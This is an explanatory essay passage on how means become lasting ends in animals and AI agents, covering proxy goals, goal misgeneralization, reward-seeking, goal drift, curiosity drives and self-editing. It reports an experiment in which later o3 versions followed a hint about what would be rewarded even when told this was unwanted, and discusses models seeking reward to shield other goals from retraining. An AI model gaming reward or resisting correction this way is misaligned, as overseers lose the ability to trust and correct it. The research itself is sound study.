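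Allport's human examples mostly fail to show a means being pursued for itself, because people get so much else from what they do. The sailor may miss the company or the feeling of being good at his job. The miser's money is still useful to him, since he could spend it tomorrow. Allport also describes a mother who at first looks after an unwanted child out of fear of the neighbours and the law, and later loves him even when he has become a criminal and a burden to her. Her love plainly no longer depends on that fear, but caring for a baby might have awakened an innate tendency to become attached. In that case, the fear kept her near the child until a built-in drive took over.

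So the evidence supports a weaker form of functional autonomy. A motive can outlast its original reason, sometimes by decades, and knowing that reason then tells us little about what the person will do next. But something else may still sustain the motive. A motive that nothing else sustains is easiest to produce in a program, where an engineer can stop the learning that would otherwise reduce the old value.

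### Proxy goals in trained programs

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers what would happen if training produced a program that itself searched for ways to achieve some goal. Training selects the program for scoring well on the designer's objective, but the program's own goal need only lead to good scores during training. The paper calls such a substitute goal a proxy. In one of its examples, designers train a robot to clean a floor, and the robot acquires the goal of getting dust into its vacuum cleaner. During training, it gets dust by cleaning the floor. Later it finds a larger supply in the soil of the potted plants.

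The designer wants the robot to collect dust so that the floor gets clean, but the robot cleans the floor in order to collect dust. Marklund and colleagues studied a related confusion of means and ends in reward functions that people write or infer. Here, the program may learn the wrong end even when the reward function is entirely correct.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gave early demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which a program still acts competently in new surroundings but towards a goal its designers didn't intend. The best-known case is the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level. That agent may never have had the coin as a goal, so it isn't a clear case of a means becoming an end.

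Another, more relevant experiment by Langosco and co-authors rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so nearly every key was worth having. When the proportions were reversed, the agent kept collecting keys it had no chests for. It had never been rewarded for picking up a key, so its attraction to keys came from the reward for opening chests. However, the agent was no longer learning during the test, so, like the rats with the disconnected lever, it could not correct itself. The result therefore shows that its attraction to keys outlasted their usefulness, but not that it would have survived further training.

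Varying the training environments helps only if pursuing the means interferes with the end often enough to affect training. Suppose that collecting every key loses all the reward in one level out of 100 and nothing in the rest. An agent that does so still gets 99% of the average reward it could have had, so training puts little pressure on it to change. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares this kind of training with methods that concentrate on the levels with the most regret, which is the gap between the reward the agent got and what it could have got. In simulated grids, agents trained on randomly varied levels still pursued unintended goals. The regret-based methods were more robust, but they didn't always find the intended policy.

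### Reward as a goal, or as what shapes the goals

Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that an agent trained on reward does not necessarily want reward, or value keys and coins only as means to it. The training rule uses reward to adjust the program after it acts, making whatever computations led to the rewarded action more likely to control behaviour next time. The program can learn this way without representing reward at all, just as a kitten can learn without representing dopamine.

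Turner's argument has a surprising consequence for an agent that discovers a button that gives it reward. Suppose that training has made the agent care about clearing up rubbish. It can foresee that pressing the button would train it to care about pressing the button, after which less rubbish would get cleared, so it has a reason to leave the button alone. On this account, a reward function shapes an agent's ends without becoming one of them. (It does less to shape them if the agent never tries the behaviour that it rewards.)

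Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk, argued in 2022 that training could lead a capable agent to want reward itself. Each proxy sometimes fails to bring reward, because designers make mistakes and human judges can be fooled. An agent that understands its own training can do better by working out what will be rewarded in each case, so training favours agents that do this. Turner's point about the update rule shows that a desire for reward isn't automatic, but it leaves open whether enough training on enough different tasks would produce one.

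An experiment on OpenAI's o3 provides some evidence for Cotra's side. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* compares versions of the model from different points in a stage of training that rewarded capability. The prompt gave instructions but hinted that a different answer, an odd number, would get a higher reward. Later versions followed the hint more often than earlier ones. The pattern also held when the prompt called the reward a "score" or "grade", but not when it called it a "cost", so the models weren't simply obeying any hint. Some still followed it after being told that this was unwanted and that people would read their reasoning. The released o3 followed the hint less often, probably because of later safety training.

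The model had evidently learned to look for what would be rewarded, but one of the researchers writes that they can't tell whether it wanted reward for its own sake. A model might also seek reward to prevent further training from changing some other goal. One commenter objected that a model with such a plan wouldn't fall for such an obvious trap, because doing so would reveal the plan. The researcher replied that developers rarely retrain a model heavily over behaviour like this, so the model could reasonably think it had little to lose. Removing the suspected payoff might not settle the question, because this model reasoned at such length about the purpose of each test that its answers would fit nearly any interpretation.

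Richard Ngo, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a process that could undo functional autonomy. In *Value Systematization* (2023), he suggests that an agent which reflects on its values may come to see them as special cases of something simpler and broader. For example, a person who cares about honesty, kindness and fairness might decide that what matters is everyone's happiness. Honesty would then become a means again, and the person might lie when that made people happier. A trained agent separately attached to keys, coins and high scores could similarly reorganise those attachments under a single end, which might be reward or something no one had trained it on. People do sometimes reason this way, though many keep their separate values when they notice that a theory conflicts with them. Ngo's proposal is a conjecture about future systems.

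### Experiments on goals that outlive their reward

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. Agents still favoured the colour and shape of their first goal after three million steps of training in which neither was rewarded. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds.

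Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training adjusts only the values of the current goal's features, and stops when the object is valuable enough. To simplify their model, suppose that an object is valuable enough when its value reaches 2, every feature starts at 0, and features of the same object change equally.

| Training | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
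|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a blue diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After further training on a blue cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The blue cross starts the second stage with a value of 1 because it is blue, so its value has to rise by only 1 more, and that increase is split between its two features. The value of diamonds doesn't change. The agent ends up valuing diamonds twice as much as crosses, although only the cross is now part of its goal. The real agents also strengthened the shared feature and learned less about the new one. The full model correctly predicted which object an agent would prefer in 88% of clear cases, compared with 77% for a version that ignored the first stage of training.

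The conditions made it easy for the first goals to persist. The second-stage mazes contained only the new goal, so the agents could not learn that blue diamonds no longer earned a reward. In Brown and Young's model, an unrewarded object does lose value if it is present during training. They also trained only one agent on each sequence of goals. The blue diamond had been a rewarded end, so the experiment shows that an old end can survive retraining, which is not quite the same as a means becoming an end.

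Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested an actual means, a key that opens a locked door. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal square. When the door blocked the way, the model fetched the key every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. In another grid, with two equally short routes, it picked up a key lying on one of them in 67% of runs.

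Nobody had trained the model on these grids, so its apparent weak liking for keys may have another explanation. It had read a great deal of text in which keys turn out to be useful, and the prompt explained what keys and doors did. It may have taken the key in case it was needed, or because keys in puzzles usually are. An experimenter could test this by telling the model plainly that the grid has no door and seeing whether the 17% falls.

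Dan Hendrycks and co-authors call it "intrinsification" when an AI system adopts a means as a lasting end. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues looked for early signs of it in a simulated investment fund. They told language models to reduce the carbon emissions of the fund's holdings, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. The longer the models spent on profit, the worse they did at returning to the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift after 64. The models failed more often by keeping profitable shares they already held than by buying new ones.

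Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared, so the distance from the original instructions wasn't the main cause. When they filled the phase with examples of the model answering in random text, the drift grew with the number of examples. They suspect the models were continuing the pattern of their own earlier answers, though most of the correlations were too weak to be statistically significant. If so, the models had acquired something closer to a habit than a desire for profit itself. The effect lasted only as long as the conversation, because the experiment didn't change the models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

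*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models with the goals swapped, so that cutting emissions was the means and profit the end. Most of them recognised when to switch. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had failed to switch back, many put new money into profitable shares while keeping the low-emission shares they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio after the longer version of the test. The others could name the right goal and were spending new money on it, so they probably hadn't adopted emissions as an end. They had left an earlier decision in place, as people often do with investments they would no longer buy.

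## Predicting which drives persist

A drive's persistence can mean that it lasts while the agent goes on learning, that it would survive the agent's own reflection (or editing, if the agent can change its motives), or that it reappears in the agent's successors. A sweet tooth, for example, usually lasts through decades of eating. But someone trying to lose weight might gladly take a pill that removed it, if one existed, and a robot that took over that person's job would have no sweet tooth.

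The table gives predictions for pure cases: a built-in reward, a learned value like the cat's liking for the can opener, a means the agent works out by planning, and a pattern a language model imitates from human text.

| Source of the behaviour | While the agent keeps learning | If the agent can edit its motives | In the agent's successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in reward | Lasts, though a reward for novelty shrinks as things become familiar | Stays if the agent has come to want the thing itself, and may go if it doesn't | Stays if designers or selection keep the reward |
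| Stored learned value | Fades after the payoff stops, if the agent keeps meeting the evidence | Goes if the agent notices that the payoff has stopped | Offspring have to relearn it, but copies of a program inherit it |
| Planned means | Stops when the agent learns that it no longer helps | Stays as long as it helps | Reappears in any successor with the same goal and enough foresight |
| Imitated pattern | Lasts until further training changes it, and varies with the prompt | Depends on the character the model is imitating | Reappears if developers train the successor on similar text |

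A subgoal that an agent adopts through planning is the easiest of these to stop but the hardest to remove permanently, because the agent can derive it again. An engineer could erase everything a robot had learned about protecting its battery, but if the robot can reason and still has work to do, it will soon realize that it needs to protect the battery. Removing a built-in reward has a delayed effect, because the agent keeps the values it learned from that reward until they fade.

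### Fading out curiosity

Byrnes expects that an AI designed like a brain would need a curiosity drive early in training, when it knows nothing about the world and can't work out what would be worth knowing. He thinks its developers could probably switch the drive off later. In his example, a capable system trying to invent a better solar cell would have learned by then that looking into surprises tends to help, so it would look into them for that reason. Similarly, a person may read an extremely dull book because it will help with a project, even though they are more curious about almost anything else.

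Byrnes wants the curiosity drive removed because it can compete with things people care about. A curious machine outside a burning house might be torn between rescuing the man inside and learning how people behave when they are on fire. A machine that only wanted the man to live would still consider every way of getting him out.

Another participant thought that switching off curiosity would be dangerous because circumstances change, and the machine might fail to notice a fire hose or the heat of the floor. Byrnes replied that this is like insisting that a chess program needs an innate drive to protect its queen, because the queen matters so much and the program might not learn to protect it in every new position. He said the chess claim is plainly wrong, since AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays very well without such a drive. He added that if an onlooker can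 see that a machine isn't revising its decisions enough, a sufficiently intelligent and self-aware machine can see that too and correct the problem.

The analogy is better for queens than for curiosity. A chess program that carelessly loses its queen soon loses the game, so it gets plenty of evidence of its mistake. An agent that has stopped exploring may get no evidence at all, like the slot-machine player that gave up on the better machine after one unlucky pull. An onlooker can point out the fire hose only because the onlooker looked around. (AlphaZero also had some exploration built in, since its designers added random noise to its choice of moves in training games.)

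Byrnes's proposal therefore depends on how well the agent can judge the value of looking for things it doesn't know about. He has suggested elsewhere that designers should let the drive fade gradually as better strategies take over, which seems safer than removing it at once. They could test whether the agent still finds useful things by hiding one where it has no particular reason to look, and repeating the test as the drive weakens.

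### How designers reduce the bonus in training

Designers of language models already fade out rewards for exploration. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), these models explore mainly because they choose each token partly at random, and some training methods add a reward for novelty. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained models on maths problems with a bonus for correct or incorrect answers that the model itself found unlikely:

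total reward = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × surprise)

Here r is the reward for the answer, and surprise is −log p, as before, averaged over the answer's tokens. The number α scales the surprise, and κ caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward. If ω is 1, κ is 3 and a wrong answer has a reward of −1, the bonus can raise that reward to −0.67 at most, so it stays negative however surprising the answer is. ω starts large and shrinks during training. Dai and colleagues report a gain of about three points on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition.

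Two comparisons suggest that fading the bonus helps. In *ICPO* (2025), which used a bonus based on a language model's confidence in its answers, every schedule that reduced the bonus did better than a constant one. The best schedule first raised the bonus, then reduced it. In *AlphaSAGE* (2025), a program that searches for formulas to predict share prices did better with reward weights that declined linearly or exponentially than with constant ones. However, those weights applied to another reward term as well as novelty.

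Some designers reduce the exploration bonus during training but never remove it. *PEAR* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, lowers the weight on exploration from 1 to 0.55 halfway through training and to 0.1 at the end.

We would expect these results if Byrnes is right, but they don't test his main claim. Training runs end at a known time, so exploring near the end has little use. A large bonus at that point also rewards the model for answers it should avoid. Both would make a fading bonus work better even if the model never learned to seek information deliberately. A direct test would remove the bonus and then give the trained model an unfamiliar problem that required it to seek information.

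### An agent that can edit its own drives

No animal can delete a drive, so predictions about self-editing rest mostly on argument. Suppose the agent that gets a bonus of 0.1 for trying a new slot machine could delete the bonus before its last pull. The old machine pays 0.55 coins on average and the new one pays 0.5, so the agent will choose the new machine if it keeps the bonus and the old one if it doesn't. If it wants both coins and novelty, it keeps the bonus, because the new machine is worth 0.6 to it and the old one only 0.55. If it wants only coins and regards the bonus as an unwanted influence on its choices, it deletes the bonus, which raises its expected winnings from 0.5 to 0.55.

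Whether an agent would keep a built-in reward for novelty depends on what training has led it to want. Agents with the same reward function can differ in this because, as Alex Turner argued, a reward can shape an agent's ends without being one of them. Knowing that an agent has the reward is therefore not enough to predict whether it would keep it.

An agent could also change a drive instead of removing it. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys the variety of its games until it gains the ability to watch its own code. The games then stop seeming varied, because it sees the same routine evaluate every position. He has a small fear that understanding intelligence completely would have the same effect on him, though he doesn't predict it. He says a mind that could edit itself could reasonably exempt its own basic workings from boredom, just as people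 don't get bored of breathing.

### How a learned behaviour can become innate

Learning can affect which behaviours later generations inherit, even though it doesn't change the genes an animal passes on. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect. *Evolution, Learning, and Instinct* describes it in two steps. First, animals that can learn something useful leave more offspring, so the ability to learn it spreads. Then, because learning takes time and energy and sometimes involves dangerous mistakes, animals born with part of the behaviour have an advantage, and the behaviour may eventually become instinctive.

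Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated the effect with organisms whose brains had 20 possible connections. A brain was useful only if all 20 were right. Each connection had a gene that set it correctly, set it incorrectly or left it open. An organism with open connections tried random settings for them until it found the right combination or ran out of tries.

Without learning, an organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection has nothing to work on until chance produces all 20. With learning, being nearly right pays. In the version that Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, describe, an organism born with the right brain has a fitness of 20, one that never finds it has a fitness of 1, and one that finds it on guess g, out of a possible 1,000, has

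fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1000).

Each open connection halves the chance that a guess succeeds. The table shows the resulting average fitness when all the other connections are correct.

| Open connections | Chance that one guess succeeds | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 19.8 |
| 0 | no guess needed | 20 |

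In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, selection strongly favours organisms that have five connections left to learn over those that have ten, but inheriting the last three instead of learning them raises fitness by less than 1%. Hinton and Nowlan noticed that genes leaving connections open to learning remained in the population for this reason. Fontanari and Santos argue that the simulation therefore showed only that selection favours the ability to learn, not that the learned behaviour becomes innate. They ran it many thousands of times, each time until every organism had the same genes. All 20 connections became innate in about 17% of runs, after roughly 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that without learning this would happen in about one run in ten million.

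When simulated organisms had many more guesses, the behaviour became fully innate less often, because learning it carried almost no penalty. So even a very useful behaviour may remain learned indefinitely if animals learn it quickly and safely, and is more likely to become instinctive if learning it is slow or very risky. The simulation is unusually harsh, though, because it rewards only the complete behaviour. Hinton and Nowlan concede that learning does little to help a behaviour become innate if half-formed versions are already useful, and Fontanari and Santos think all-or-nothing structures are unlikely in nature.

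Learning also requires a goal. The simulated organisms stop guessing once they have the right brain, so they must be able to recognise it. Hinton and Nowlan point out that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can occur. They suggest that some traits that are now innate were once goals that an animal's ancestors had to learn to reach. For instance, the ancestors of cats may have found catching small moving things rewarding and learned to pounce on them long before kittens pounced by instinct.

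### When learning isn't worth it

In *Learning Not to Learn*, Lange and Sprekeler (2020) asked when an agent should start with a fixed behaviour and when it should learn one. Each of their agents lives for a set number of pulls, choosing between two slot machines. One always pays 0. The other has an average payout that differs from life to life, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation that measures how varied the agents' environments are. Its payouts also vary from pull to pull, which makes the average harder to learn.

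If there were no such noise, one pull would reveal everything. It would cost 1 on average, and the agent would then use the uncertain machine for the rest of its life if the average turned out to be positive. Trying the machine pays if

(T − 1) × average of max(μ, 0) > 1,

where T is the number of pulls in a life and μ is the uncertain machine's average.

| Standard deviation of μ | Chance that the uncertain machine is better | Shortest life in which trying it pays |
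|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 237 pulls |
| 1 | 15.9% | 14 pulls |
| 2 | 30.9% | 4 pulls |

When rewards are noisy, the agent must live longer for learning to be worthwhile, because it needs several pulls to learn the average reward. A fixed behaviour can therefore be best either because it is right in nearly every environment, as a flight reflex is, or because learning the right behaviour would leave the agent too little time to use it. In the second case, the agent would do much better if it already knew the right behaviour, but it still shouldn't try to learn it.

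Lange and Sprekeler then trained recurrent networks on these problems, using the method that had led earlier networks to explore from reward alone. The networks learned to explore in roughly the conditions where exploring was mathematically the better strategy, and elsewhere they always chose the safe machine. Near the boundary between these conditions, some of 1,000 identically trained networks explored and others never tried the uncertain machine. So an agent's environment and lifespan may not be enough to predict whether it has inherited a tendency to explore.

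In a maze, networks trained for short lives went straight to a small reward that was always in the same place, while those trained for longer lives searched for larger rewards that moved from one life to the next. Networks did worse when their lives at test were longer or shorter than in training, so an inherited tendency can persist in conditions that no longer suit it. By the same reasoning, short-lived animals should generally explore less than long-lived ones, other things being equal.

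### Minds that can be copied

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on artificial intelligence, argues that much of this doesn't apply to machines. He says a kitten has to practise pouncing because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its skull, and the genome can't hold everything the adult has learned. But the makers of a robotic cat can train one network and copy it into every new body. Each copy would need only to adjust to small differences in its legs and joints, and Gwern points to robots that do this within seconds after training in many varied simulations. A copy that had trouble could learn from the recorded experience of all the others.

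He argues similarly that curiosity is worth having only for some agents in some environments. The environment must contain things worth learning, and the agent must be able to remember and use them, and live long enough for the benefits to make up for the effort of finding them. Machines that share experience can divide that work among themselves. They can also start with a vast record of what people have tried, including people's mistakes.

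A group of agents could explore well even if none of them were curious. Gwern's method is a version of Thompson sampling that spreads the hypotheses across the agents and pools the results. The slot-machine player that gives the new machine a 20% chance of being better never returns to it for that reason. But if 100 such players each committed to one hypothesis in proportion to its plausibility, about 20 would use the new machine, apparently out of conviction rather than curiosity, and the rest would soon learn from the pooled results whether it was better.

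The argument about play assumes that play is practice, which some studies support but Sharpe's meerkat research does not. Even if a robotic cat had no need to play, it might play anyway, because copying a network copies all its tendencies, including any left over from training. The tendency would remain until engineers removed it or selected against it. Animals pass on their reward systems but not their learned values. Copying a program preserves both, so a learned subgoal can persist across generations of programs without becoming part of the reward function.

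Gwern's argument also still requires exploration, but at an earlier stage, since someone, or some earlier program, has to gather the experience that the copies share. One reader of Soares's post on curiosity similarly argued that a superintelligent planner could seek information purely as a means to other goals, but that its designers first have to produce such a planner, and a curiosity drive is an effective way to do that.

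### Novelty rewards in open-ended search

Recent experiments give this reply some support. In *CURIO*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that search for better solutions to mathematical problems with no known best answer. An evaluator scored each attempt, and training adjusted the model towards those that scored well. The model risks settling too early on whatever works best so far and never improving an approach that starts badly.

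Feng and colleagues added a small network that predicts how the model's internal state will change after each token. When the model chooses an unlikely token, a larger than usual prediction error increases its reward. The weight on this bonus declines during training but stays above zero. Compared with the same training without the bonus, average results over three runs improved on five of six mathematical problems, by up to 18.3%, and matched the best reported result on the sixth. The models also did better at removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells.

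These models had the advantages Gwern describes, since they started with weights trained on an enormous amount of human text and learned from a shared record of attempts. A reward for novelty still helped, which is evidence against the idea that such advantages make novelty rewards useless in training. It is much weaker evidence about whether the finished system needs one.

The evidence is limited to three runs, and unpredictable internal states aren't the same as new ideas. Programs written with the bonus differed more from one another in structure, but Feng and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the programs expressed different ideas or that the extra variety caused the improvement.

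### Would an efficient agent get bored?

Yudkowsky thinks that a machine which explored efficiently would lack human boredom, which he considers one of the most valuable human qualities. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he observes that people don't tire of breathing or of forming beliefs from evidence, but do tire of playing the same level of a video game, even if its colours change slightly. They want a steady supply of novelty somewhere between those extremes. This taste may have evolved because it made people explore, but they now want novelty for its own sake.

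A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would look for better ways to make them for as long as the search was worth the resources, then use the best method over and over. Yudkowsky similarly imagines aliens who play the most exciting level of the most exciting game ever found for as long as their civilisation lasts, perhaps while unconscious machines look for a better one.

Tim Tyler, a frequent critic of Yudkowsky's essays, replied that boredom is a universal instrumental value. An efficient agent with a large unexplored space avoids revisiting places, and Tyler counts this as boredom. On his view, the paperclip machine stops being bored only because it has run out of places to look. He also thinks people's boredom is partly instrumental, because it depends so much on the task. Most people don't get bored with food or sex, so evolution can't simply have wired in one general rate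 of boredom.

Another critic argued that boredom will survive because, as long as intelligent agents keep changing one another's surroundings, those that stop learning will lose out to competitors. He pointed out that parrots, dogs and people suffer from boredom while spiders and sea urchins apparently don't, and he connected this with long lives, large brains and varied surroundings. His evidence about spiders and sea urchins was mainly that they don't move much, which is weak evidence about whether they get bored.

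Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "boredom". Tyler uses the word for any tendency to stop repeating things while something better remains to be found, and Yudkowsky agrees that an efficient agent would have that tendency. Yudkowsky uses it for a desire for novelty that continues when nothing useful is left to find, and Tyler's argument gives no reason to expect that desire in a paperclip machine. In a later exchange, Yudkowsky accepted that efficient agents would converge on the same way of balancing exploration against exploitation, but said that it would lead to a future people would consider worthless. Tyler saw no good reason to think so.

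Yudkowsky and the critic who relied on competition disagree on a factual question, which is how long exploration will keep producing useful discoveries. After 99 wins and 99 losses on a slot machine, an agent that wants only coins can learn almost nothing more from it and has almost no reason to test it further. If someone replaced the machines every 30 pulls, the same agent would have to keep exploring forever. Yudkowsky's paperclip machine is in something like the first case, while the critic expects the second. They also disagree about whether useful exploration would be varied enough to satisfy people, which is a question of value that no measurement of the agent can settle.

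Human boredom may be less uniform than Yudkowsky supposes. The economist Robin Hanson objected that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and want new cars and promotions mostly as signs of status. Another commenter contrasted people who can play *Mario Kart* thousands of times with people who must have the new *Final Fantasy*.

### Competition and play

Competition could preserve useful curiosity while eliminating play, a possibility Bostrom raised in a 2004 paper on the future of human evolution. People enjoy games, art, humour and conversation because that enjoyment was useful to their ancestors or was a by-product of something useful, but it may not stay useful. If minds could copy themselves, those that spent all their resources on work and reproduction might outnumber those that spent some on enjoying life, and the future could consist of endless repetitive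 work.

Even a small disadvantage can nearly eliminate a drive if nothing offsets it. Suppose two kinds of program start in equal numbers, and one uses a tenth of its resources on play that brings no benefit. If this makes it leave 10% fewer copies in each round, then after 50 rounds it has 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, as many members as the other kind. Play would survive much better if it improved the programs' work enough to make up for the resources it used, or if the programs didn't compete for the right to copy themselves. Bostrom thought preventing such an outcome might require global coordination.

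The critic who expects competition to preserve boredom may be right about the desire to learn but wrong about everything people enjoy that teaches them nothing useful. Whether a drive survives selection depends on whether it still does the agent more good than harm and on who decides which agents get copied, not on whether the drive is innate.

### Whether a curious machine would keep people around

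Even a lasting curiosity drive would not ensure that a very powerful AI preserved humanity. Some people hope it would, since there is so much to learn about us, but Soares replies that keeping humans around isn't the most effective or efficient way to satisfy curiosity. A machine rewarded for novelty might get more of it elsewhere, and Byrnes suggests that an undirected curiosity drive could lead a machine to spend eternity finding patterns in the shapes of clouds.

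Even a machine that found people fascinating might not treat them well. Its interest might fade as they became predictable, and until then it might prefer experiments they would hate, as in Byrnes's example of the burning house. A machine that was only curious about people would have no reason to protect them after it had learned everything about them, unlike one that valued their lives.
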